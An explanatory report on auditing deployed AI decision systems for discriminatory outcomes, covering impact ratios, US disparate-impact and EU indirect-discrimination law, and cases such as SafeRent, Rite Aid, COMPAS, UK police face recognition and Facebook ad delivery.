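# Auditing deployed AI systems for discriminatory outcomes: the evidence and the law

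## What does an outcome audit measure, and what does the law ask it to show?

Employers, landlords, lenders, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide whom to hire, house, lend to, insure or investigate. An outcome audit compares a deployed system's decisions across groups of people who share a protected characteristic, which is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. The auditor does not have to read the system's code, but does need a record of who applied, what decision each person received and which group each person belongs to.

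*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. It distinguishes retrospective audits, which examine past behaviour, from prospective audits, which test a system before release or on hypothetical cases. Outcome audits are mostly retrospective because they examine decisions already made about real people.

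Developers usually try to deal with discrimination earlier, while they are building the system. They may balance the training data so that it includes enough people from each group, and they may remove variables such as race and sex. They may also test the finished model on a held-out sample, meaning past cases that were not used in training.

Removing the variables is the easiest of these measures and probably the weakest. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim points out that any sufficiently rich dataset is likely to contain proxies, variables that carry information about a protected characteristic without naming it. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race. The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reports that removal may also make the bias harder to detect.

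Balancing the data helps only if the data are accurate. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on supervisors' ratings, and the supervisors underrate women. Adding more women to the data then adds more unfair ratings. (Kim makes this argument about a slightly different remedy, hiring some low-scoring candidates at random to see how they perform, but it applies here too.) A held-out sample has the same weakness, because its "correct answers" are ratings from the same supervisors.

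Kim was replying to Joshua Kroll and colleagues, who had doubted that auditing could do much because nobody can test every possible input and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time the auditor reports. That is a good objection to treating an audit as a permanent certificate. Narla (2026) reaches a similar view in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, which evaluates one fairness correction in eight settings, including credit, healthcare and education. Narla finds a single audit at deployment unreliable as a guide because retraining or a change in the user base can shift the results. But the objection is much weaker against an audit of decisions already made, where the only inputs that matter are those of the people who applied.

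### Selection rates and impact ratios

The basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision. Dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (group's selection rate) ÷ (highest group's selection rate)

The invented figures below describe an employer that uses one screening system for two jobs.

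| Job | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | A | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Warehouse | B | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Office | A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Office | B | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | A | 300 | 110 | 36.7% | 0.93 |
| Both jobs | B | 300 | 118 | 39.3% | 1.00 |

For the office job, applicants from group B are selected at 60% of the rate of group A, well below the 80% threshold that the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, uses to flag possible discrimination. Pooling the two jobs hides this gap. Group B's overall selection rate is slightly higher than group A's because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, where the system selects more people. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers studying the hiring-assessment vendor pymetrics had warned about this kind of pooling across positions and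 employers.

The same thing can happen across the stages of one hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a semi-automated recruitment system at Barcelona's public employment agency, found equal results overall but substantial disparities between stages, demographic groups and employment sectors. So an auditor has to decide what counts as one decision before calculating anything, and that choice can determine whether the audit finds a disparity.

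Selection rates also don't measure whether the decisions were correct. When a system predicts something, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, an auditor may care more about its errors. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes a dispute over COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used in US criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool's false positive rates were discriminatory because, among people who did not reoffend, it marked Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group.

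Both sides can be right. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people in one group go on to reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool labels high-risk reoffend, as do 10% of those it labels low-risk. The tool must then label 80 people high-risk in the first group and 20 in the second. Of the people who never reoffend, it wrongly flags 32 out of 50 in the first group (64%) and 8 out of 80 in the second (10%). Kim notes more generally that when the underlying rates differ between groups, several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. More data would not have settled the COMPAS argument, because the two sides were applying different criteria.

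### Who carries out the audits

Cen and Alur sort auditors by their relation to the organisation under audit. Internal auditors work for that organisation, which may be the vendor that built the system or the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. External auditors are independent but work under contract to the organisation. Third-party auditors have no such contract. They include regulators, journalists, non-profits and independent academic researchers.

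People outside the organization being audited conduct many of the audits that have legal consequences. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) collects 15 US civil enforcement actions over algorithms. Federal agencies brought some of these, such as the Federal Trade Commission's case over the pharmacy chain Rite Aid's facial recognition. Private individuals brought others. Rental applicants in Massachusetts sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent, and job applicants sued Workday over its screening software. In such litigation, the claimants' statistical experts do much the same work as other outcome auditors, but the defendant's experts will challenge it.

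An independent audit can still test too little. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on AI résumé screening, defends outcome audits as a way to detect discrimination without evidence of intent. But it also relays a warning that auditors may end up "rubber-stamping" flawed systems if they check only whether groups get equal results. For example, a tool that picked candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1 but would be of no use to the employer.

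### Griggs and discrimination without intent

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice, whatever the intent. The concept of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision whose facts include both kinds of discrimination. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, concerns a North Carolina power station with 95 employees, 14 of them Black.

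Until 1965 the company openly practiced disparate treatment by employing Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four other operating departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against employment discrimination, took effect on 2 July 1965. The company dropped the racial bar and began requiring a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. New employees now needed both a diploma and satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests to join any other department. A few months later the company let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension. It set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

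These rules applied to everyone, and the court of appeals found no discriminatory purpose in them, but the Supreme Court ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Title VII also forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance. Duke Power could not show this. It had adopted the requirements without meaningful study because it believed they would improve the workforce generally, and employees who had never met them were doing the same jobs satisfactorily.

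The statistics in *Griggs* look sparse compared with those in a modern audit. The Court cited census figures showing that 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12% of Black men (an impact ratio of about 0.35). For the tests, it relied on a different employment case, in which 58% of white people and 6% of Black people had passed a battery that included the same two tests (a ratio of about 0.10). Neither set of figures describes Duke Power's own applicants. Nobody needed a finer measurement, because the gaps were so wide and the court of appeals had already accepted that white workers did far better on the requirements. Most disputes over AI systems involve smaller gaps.

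### The three steps of a US claim

Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The current text divides a claim into steps, and an impact ratio covers only part of the first. The office job in the table above can illustrate these steps if we assume that the system scores résumés and rejects everyone below a cut-off.

At the first step, the claimant must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes the disparity. *Trump's Executive Order*, a defence of the doctrine by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a civil rights coalition, stresses that courts require a "significant" or "substantial" disparity. If the employer also interviews candidates and checks references, the claimant must show that the résumé score produced the gap. But if the parts of the process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole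 process as one practice.

The Supreme Court had required this link in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most workers in cannery jobs were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Court held that comparing the two workforces was not enough, because many innocent causes can produce such an imbalance and employers facing liability for the imbalance alone might resort to quotas. Congress later reversed the decision's rule on who must prove the justification but kept the causation requirement.

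Algorithms may make it easier to isolate the source of a disparity. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that this is nearly impossible when a human gatekeeper uses "holistic judgment", whereas an algorithm has a specified practice and reproducible outputs. Their argument seems right for a score that rejects people automatically, but it is less persuasive for a system like Barcelona's, where human discretion and office routine also shaped the results.

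If the claimant succeeds, the employer must show at the second step that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. For the résumé score, that would mean evidence that higher scorers do the office job better. An outcome audit contains no such evidence because its data end with the hiring decision. The employer cannot use this defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, known as disparate treatment. In one case that Chien and colleagues collected, iTutor's recruiting software allegedly rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Such a rule uses age and sex openly, so the case is one of disparate treatment.

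At the third step, the claimant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, meaning another practice that meets the same need with a smaller disparity. An auditor with access to the model is useful again here, because they can rerun the same applicants through a different model or cut-off and compare accuracy and selection rates. Employers could do this themselves, but *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) lists reasons they may not, including the risk of reverse-discrimination lawsuits.

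The statute still contains these steps, but the executive branch now disputes liability without intent. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) describes a presidential order telling agencies to eliminate the use of such liability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), would limit it to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

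### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

The nearest EU terms are direct and indirect discrimination. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) governs discrimination based on race and ethnic origin in employment, education, social protection and access to goods and services, including housing. Under Article 2, a rule or practice that looks neutral is indirect discrimination if it would leave members of one ethnic or racial group at "a particular disadvantage" relative to everyone else. The exception is a measure that pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. National rules may allow statistics as evidence of those facts.

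*CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, shows how the test works. In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, an electricity company had put its meters on pylons, six to seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. In other districts, it put them at 1.70 metres. The company said it used the higher position to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

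The Court required less proof of disadvantage than a US court would. A disadvantageous effect was enough, even without an ethnic reason for the practice, and the inequality did not have to be especially serious. The case also did not depend on a calculated ratio. The Bulgarian court had no statistics on the district's Roma population, but the parties agreed that the company used the high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma.

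The Court set a demanding standard for justification. It accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims, but the company had to prove that the tampering existed and still posed a major risk, and could not simply call it "common knowledge". High meters appeared capable of preventing tampering, so they were probably appropriate. They were necessary only if no less restrictive measure would also work, and the Bulgarian equality commission said that other distributors had moved their meters back down and used different techniques. Even if no equally effective measure existed, the national court would still have to ask whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the aim. Title VII's three steps do not include that last question, so an American employer with a job-related test and no better alternative available wins, however large the disparity.

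EU law is also strict about proxies. In *CHEZ* the Court of Justice of the European Union described a neutral criterion as one based on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic". Its *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), a press release on a Danish housing case, applies similar reasoning to a law that selected areas for the reduction of public family housing. One criterion was that more than half of an area's residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The Danish court must decide whether that criterion is based on ethnic origin. If it is, and residents fare worse as a result, the discrimination is direct. The directive has no general proportionality defence for direct discrimination, only narrow exceptions such as genuine occupational requirements. A deployer whose system relies on a near-perfect proxy for ethnicity could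 face the same problem, even if ethnicity is not one of the system's variables.

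## Why can a system that passed its tests discriminate once it is in use?

A test before release measures a model on a fixed sample of people, often at one cut-off and with clean data. The deployer then applies the model to its own applicants, chooses its own cut-off, supplies whatever data it has and relies on its staff to act on the results. Each of these steps can create a disparity that did not appear in the test, even if the vendor tested honestly and the model never changes.

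### A population unlike the test sample

Distribution shift occurs when the people a model is used on differ from the people in the data used to build and test it. The new population may contain a different mix of groups, or have different incomes or education. The outcome the model predicts may be more or less common. Sometimes the relationship between a variable and the outcome changes, so that something that used to predict loan default no longer does. Black, Gillis and Hall note in *D-Hacking* (2024) that such shifts are very common, because firms often build a model with data from one region and use it in another, or keep it for years without retraining.

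To illustrate the problem, they trained four standard types of model to equalise the selection rates of men and women, tested each on new cases from the same area, and then applied it somewhere else. They moved the mortgage models from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, to a more rural part of the region, and the income models from California to Tennessee. The table gives the difference between men's and women's selection rates, in percentage points.

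| Data | Model | Gap in the original area | Gap in the new area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| Mortgages | Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 |
| Mortgages | Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Mortgages | Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Income | Decision tree | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Income | Logistic regression | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Income | Random forest | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Income | Support vector machine | 3.3 | 11.5 |

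The gap grew in all eight cases, and the fairest model in the original area was never the fairest in the new one. All four mortgage models also became more accurate in the new area. Logistic regression's accuracy rose from 82% to 92% while its gap more than tripled, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have seen only an improvement.

Two moves are not much evidence. Black and colleagues cite a larger study by Ding and colleagues, which used US census data and found that moving a model between states could make its fairness measures better or worse. They also cite Giguere and colleagues, who found that common software for enforcing fairness mostly failed to reproduce its original results after a shift. A good test result from one population is therefore weak evidence that a system will be fair in another, though the system may do as well or better there.

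A single test can mislead even without a shift. Black and colleagues divided the mortgage data at random into training and test cases ten times. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20 points, about twice that of any other model, but in one division its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four models. A vendor that reported only that result would present the worst model as the best. Black and colleagues call this "d-hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result looks statistically significant. It can happen by accident. Averaging over many divisions of the data largely prevents it, but doesn't help with a population that the data don't include.

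### A cut-off chosen by the deployer

Many vendors sell systems that score applicants and let the deployer choose the passing score. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 in group A and -0.3 in group B.

| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 84% | 76% | 8 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50% | 38% | 12 | 0.76 |
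| 1 | 16% | 10% | 6 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1 | 0.47 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row. The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a bell curve thins out quickly towards its end, so a shift of 0.3 removes a larger share of the people above a high cut-off. The ratio drops below four-fifths once the cut-off passes about -0.24, where the system still selects 59% of group A. A vendor that tested at -1 could truthfully advertise a ratio of 0.90. An employer with many applicants for each job might then set the cut-off at 1 and get a ratio of 0.61.

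SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, scores rental applicants from 200 to 800, and landlords choose the minimum score in consultation with the company, according to a complaint that the National Consumer Law Center (2022) filed for two rejected applicants. Some landlords vary the minimum with the number of empty flats, and some require a larger deposit from applicants whose scores fall in a middle band. The same scoring model can therefore have different impact ratios in different buildings, and in the same building from one month to the next.

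British police forces have had to make this choice with face recognition. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software scores how similar two faces are and returns photographs that meet a threshold as possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test that used photographs of 401 volunteers, drawn from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. In some searches the person was not in the database, so any match was false.

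| Threshold | False matches, Black women | False matches, White women | Correct matches, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The match threshold partly determines which kind of error is unequal across groups. Raising it from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the gap in false match rates between Black and White women from 57 percentage points to 10, but the rate for Black women goes from about 5 times that for White women to about 100 times. The second ratio is imprecise because the 0.1% rate for White women represents very few searches. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the software misses more true ones, and more often for some groups than others. It finds 98% of Asian people who are in the database, 91% of White people and 87% of Black people.

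Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the chiefs reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office says that trained staff check every match by eye and look for other evidence before acting. These checks probably prevent many mistakes, but the laboratory did not test them. The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

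The results also depend on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top match in searches that returned only false matches at a threshold of 0.70. If the police searched equally for men and women of the three ethnic groups, 37% of these top matches would be Black women and 4% would be White men. If searches followed the pattern of arrests, 9% would be Black women and 29% would be White men. The laboratory concludes that whom the police search for can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

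### Proxies and inherited scores

SafeRent also shows how a proxy can cause problems in a system that never uses race. In May 2021 a property manager in Massachusetts refused to rent a flat to Mary Louis, a Black woman, because her SafeRent score was too low. She had a housing voucher, a federal subsidy that paid about 69% of her rent. Fortune (2024) reports that she appealed and sent references from two landlords showing she had paid on time or early for 16 years. The manager's staff told her they did not accept appeals and could not override the screening.

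Her case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, was largely about SafeRent's use of credit history in its score. The National Consumer Law Center cited median credit scores of 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers. About 45% of Black consumers had "subprime" scores, which lead to worse terms or no credit at all, compared with 18% of white consumers. Because credit scores differ this much between groups, they reveal a lot about race.

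The complaint also argued that credit history is a poor predictor of whether someone will pay the rent. Lenders use credit scores to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a loan, and people who run short of money tend to pay the rent first. The complaint cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 45% of people who expected to miss a bill would miss a credit card payment and 23% would miss the rent or mortgage.

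The score also left out the voucher. In Massachusetts, a public agency pays the landlord over 73% of a voucher holder's rent on average, and pays more if the tenant's income falls. Leaving this out makes voucher holders look riskier than they are. This was perhaps the strongest part of the complaint, because the applicants could make the point without knowing SafeRent's formula. The racial comparison was weaker, because the credit figures describe consumers in general rather than the people SafeRent's clients accepted or rejected.

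According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, a judge allowed the housing discrimination claims to proceed in July 2023, and the parties settled in March 2024. The court gave the settlement final approval that November without deciding whether SafeRent had discriminated. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, including legal fees. For at least five years, it will not give landlords a score or an "approve" or "decline" recommendation for voucher holders unless civil rights experts have validated the model.

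Chien and colleagues use SafeRent as an example of "cascading algorithmic bias", in which one system's biased output becomes another system's input. Past discrimination in lending affects credit scores, which then affect decisions about housing, insurance and jobs. Mixing a biased score with other information dilutes the disparity less than one might expect. Suppose two groups differ by 0.6 standard deviations on a credit score but don't differ on an unrelated measure, and a tenant score is the average of the two. The gap between the group averages halves to 0.3. But averaging also reduces the spread of the scores, from 1 to about 0.71, so the groups still differ by 0.42 standard deviations.

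When systems act one after another, their impact ratios multiply. If a first screen has a ratio of 0.90 and a second has a ratio of 0.85 among those who remain, the ratio for the whole process is about 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule even though each screen satisfies it. If two vendors supply the screens, neither will see the problem in its own tests.

Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may also favour a group through one proxy variable and disadvantage it through another, so that overall selection rates look equal. The balance may hold only for the population in the test, and the disparity would appear in a town where fewer people have the favourable characteristic. Ferrara proposes training a second model to guess each person's protected characteristic from a breakdown of how much each variable contributed to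 the first model's decision. If the second model does better than chance, the first is treating the groups differently. A vendor could run this check before release if it knows the test subjects' protected characteristics.

### Poor images and uneven responses by staff

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores until 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023), the US consumer protection agency, alleged in a complaint that the system produced thousands of false matches. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. Although the system had not passed its tests, the case is relevant because much of the alleged trouble came from how Rite Aid ran it, which a test of the vendor's software on good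 photographs would not have covered.

Rite Aid kept a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people and told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the pictures were security camera stills or phone snapshots, often blurred or badly lit. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores. Another, from a store in the Bronx, set off more than 1,000 alerts in a few months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. By comparison, the pictures in the National Physical Laboratory's test were generally of good quality, and the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches with no threshold applied.

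The burden of false accusations also depended on where Rite Aid installed face recognition. About 80% of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. With this placement, even an algorithm with equal error rates across racial groups would have produced more false accusations per person among nonwhite customers than among white customers.

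The evidence that the algorithm itself was less accurate for some groups is more indirect. The software gave each match a confidence score. Low-scoring matches were more often wrong, and they were significantly more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group and for watchlist entries with typically feminine names. But the complaint gives no false-match rate by race, and a store's neighbourhood is only a rough guide to who walked in. Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition, but it settled. According to the FTC, a court order of February 2024 resolved the case. The settlement bans the company from using the technology for security in its stores for five years.

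Staff made matters worse, according to the FTC. The alerts generally did not include the confidence score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a weak one. When an alert told them only to observe a customer or provide service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. In one store, employees called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

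The complaint does not show whether employees treated Black and white customers differently after the same kind of alert. Albright (2019) found such a difference among judges in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. A Kentucky law had made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, but judges could override that default. They did so more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. A test of the risk score alone could not have found this disparity, because it arose from the judges' decisions after the score was calculated.

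Removing human discretion isn't a safe answer either. Louis's property manager followed the score rigidly, and that is why her references made no difference.

### Decisions that become the next training data

An employer finds out how the people it hired perform, but never how the people it rejected would have performed. If its model underrates a group, few members of that group enter the data for the next version. The employer may then test the new model on past hires and find nothing wrong, because the people who were wrongly rejected are missing from the test as well. The random hiring that Kim discusses would help by supplying some of the missing outcomes.

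Policing has a stronger version of this problem, because the police create the records that a system uses to predict crime. Imagine two neighbourhoods with the same amount of crime. The police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other, only because they patrolled the first more. If they send each patrol to the place with more recorded crime, and record only what patrols see, they will add every new offence to the first neighbourhood's total. The system never gets the data that would correct it, and its predictions appear to come true.

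*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied PredPol's predictive policing algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in poorer and largely nonwhite neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find extra crime, the algorithm's predictions for those areas rose further. This simulation shows how a feedback loop can form, but it doesn't measure how often one has formed in practice.

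### Optimisation by an advertising auction

An employer can advertise a job to men and women equally and still reach mostly men. Each time someone opens a page, an automated auction decides which advertisement to show, and platforms such as Facebook consider both the advertiser's bid and how likely the person is to respond. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. A thousand views by men are then worth $20, and a thousand views by women are worth $10. If rival advertisers offer the equivalent of $15 per thousand views of either group, the employer wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so only men see the job advertisement even though nobody chose to exclude women.

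Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested for such effects on Facebook in *Discrimination through Optimization*. They bought real advertisements, gave them identical target audiences and compared who saw them. Facebook reported viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race. They built an audience with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from the regions in Facebook's reports. They also ran advertisements with the regions swapped, so that they would not mistake local differences for racial ones.

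In the most skewed cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The advertiser's budget also affected who saw an advertisement. One campaign's audience went from over 55% men on the smallest budgets to under 45% on the largest, apparently because women's attention costs more and advertisers with small budgets lose those auctions.

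To test whether the skew arose because men and women clicked on different things, the researchers made images almost completely transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. Facebook still delivered the stereotypically male and female images to different audiences. Since users had nothing to react to, Facebook's software must have been classifying the images and predicting who would be interested.

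Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) found in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was skewed by gender even when the jobs required similar qualifications. Different qualifications might have given a platform a legitimate reason to show the jobs to different people, so they paired jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differ, such as delivery drivers for Domino's, who are mostly men, and for Instacart, who are mostly women. The skew on Facebook matched the gender makeup of the existing workforces. They did not find such a skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that advertising auctions do not make it unavoidable. In 2024 they found racial skew in Facebook's delivery of advertisements for universities, two years after its parent company, Meta, had settled a US federal case over housing advertisements.

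These experiments measure who saw an advertisement, not how many people missed a job as a result. But they reveal a gap in ordinary outcome audits. An employer's records begin with the people who applied, so its impact ratio could be 1.00 even if most women never saw the vacancy.

### What better design could catch

Several of these problems can be detected before release. A vendor can calculate impact ratios at every plausible cut-off, average its results over many different splits of the data, and try the model on populations from different regions. It can also test face recognition on blurred pictures. Someone who understands housing vouchers could have read SafeRent's list of variables and noticed that vouchers were missing. Black and colleagues recommend that vendors decide in advance which fairness tests they will run, document all of them, and give deployers an easy way to repeat the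 tests on their own data.

Other problems depend on facts that do not exist until the system is in use. A vendor can simulate a feedback loop or rehearse the work with a few employees, but it cannot know which cut-off a landlord will choose next year, how store staff will behave unsupervised, or what rival advertisers will bid. The only way to find out is to observe the system in use and record what happens. Rite Aid's first system had no way to record whether an alert was right. Its later system had one, and company policy required employees to use it, but the FTC found that they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts.

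## How can auditors and claimants get the data?

An auditor of a system in use needs records that the deployer or vendor holds and that rejected applicants rarely see. Kim and Eisler argue that this shortage of information, not any weakness in the law, explains why there has been no wave of successful disparate-impact claims over algorithms. They disagree with the widely held view among legal scholars that opaque models fit existing doctrine badly and that legislators need to write new law.

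Kim and Eisler think the doctrine suits algorithms better than it suits people. An algorithm is consistent because it applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager may judge two identical résumés differently depending on the time of day. An algorithm is also replicable, so an investigator can run it again on the same applicants or change one input and see what happens. Finally, they call it "flat", meaning it is a single fixed process, while a manager's decision mixes stated criteria with unconscious bias, mood and workplace culture.

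They contrast two cases. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the claimants challenged decisions that thousands of managers had made at their own discretion, and the Supreme Court found no common way of exercising that discretion that could tie 1.5 million claims together. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court described the company's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy" and allowed a nationwide collective action. (That was a preliminary ruling in 2025, not a finding that the software discriminates.)

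Kim and Eisler say this argument also holds for language models. A model can give different answers to the same question, but they say the answers come from a fixed distribution, so patterns across many applicants stay stable. They cite an experiment by An and colleagues in which language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and showed consistent racial and gender disparities. This reasoning works for a fixed version of a model, but vendors update their models, and the version that rejected a claimant may be gone by the time an investigator arrives. Chien and colleagues say investigators still need reliable methods for reconstructing old versions from fragments of code and deployment logs.

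### When the algorithm is only part of the decision

A model's outputs can show no disparity between groups even when the final decisions do. Landlords who used SafeRent chose their own minimum scores, and Rite Aid's employees decided what to do about each alert. The invented figures below describe an employer whose software screens applicants before recruiters choose whom to interview.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
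|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 200 | 200 | – |
| Passed the software's cut-off | 100 (50%) | 90 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Interviewed, among those who passed | 60 (60%) | 36 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Interviewed, among all applicants | 60 (30%) | 36 (18%) | 0.60 |

Separating the software's effect from the recruiters' requires each applicant's score, the cut-off in force at the time and the recruiter's decision. An auditor who tests only the software will find a ratio of 0.90 and may see little to worry about, while a claimant who has only the final results will find 0.60 and may blame the software, although most of the gap came from the recruiters' decisions.

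Staff decisions are a larger problem for Kim and Eisler's argument than system settings are. Somebody can write down a SafeRent landlord's minimum score and an investigator can apply it again, but nobody can re-run a Rite Aid employee's decision to call the police. Even there, a log of alerts and confidence scores gives an investigator more to work with than a guard's unrecorded suspicion would, which is the comparison Kim and Eisler are making.

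They describe two gaps in what claimants know. Many applicants don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who suspect it can't tell which program in a chain of intake, résumé parsing and scoring rejected them. Applicants also see only their own result, so they can't compare groups. In the example above, claimants lack the record of versions, settings and staff decisions too. No single legal route provides all of this information.

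### What each level of access can prove

Access to a system ranges from a list of its decisions to a complete copy of the model.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only, with each person's group | Whether the whole process selected groups at different rates | Which step caused the gap, and whether a fairer method would work as well |
| Queries: the auditor submits cases and sees the results | Whether changing one variable changes the result, and how selection rates move with the cut-off | Who really applied, which cut-off the deployer used and what its staff did |
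| Full model | How the model combines its variables and which proxies affect its scores | The same facts about applicants, settings and staff |

*Access and Evidence in AI Auditing*, a 2024 presentation by Cen and Alur, recommends query access as the minimum. Query access works on any kind of model, reveals little about proprietary technology and lets the auditor test the model on hypothetical applicants. The presentation also considers access to the training data, the training procedure and the untrained model's structure. These can expose unbalanced data or an odd design choice, but none of them is enough to establish how the finished model behaves, because good data can still produce bad outcomes and many different models can come from the same structure.

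Cen and Alur concede that queries alone can be inefficient, or even ineffective, if the auditor doesn't know what to ask. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million possible combinations of inputs. Outcome records largely solve this problem because they show which combinations real people have. An auditor with both query access and outcome records can run the real applicants through the model at the actual cut-off, then check how far the final decisions differ from the model's results.

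Finding a less discriminatory alternative usually requires more than querying the system. An auditor can test a different cut-off with queries alone, but also needs the training data to retrain the model without a suspect variable. To check that the new version predicts job performance or loan repayment, the auditor needs records of what happened to the people selected.

### Court discovery

Discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, offers broader access than any other route. The federal rules allow requests for any non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. In principle this covers every level of access in the table, along with the emails in which a deployer discussed its settings.

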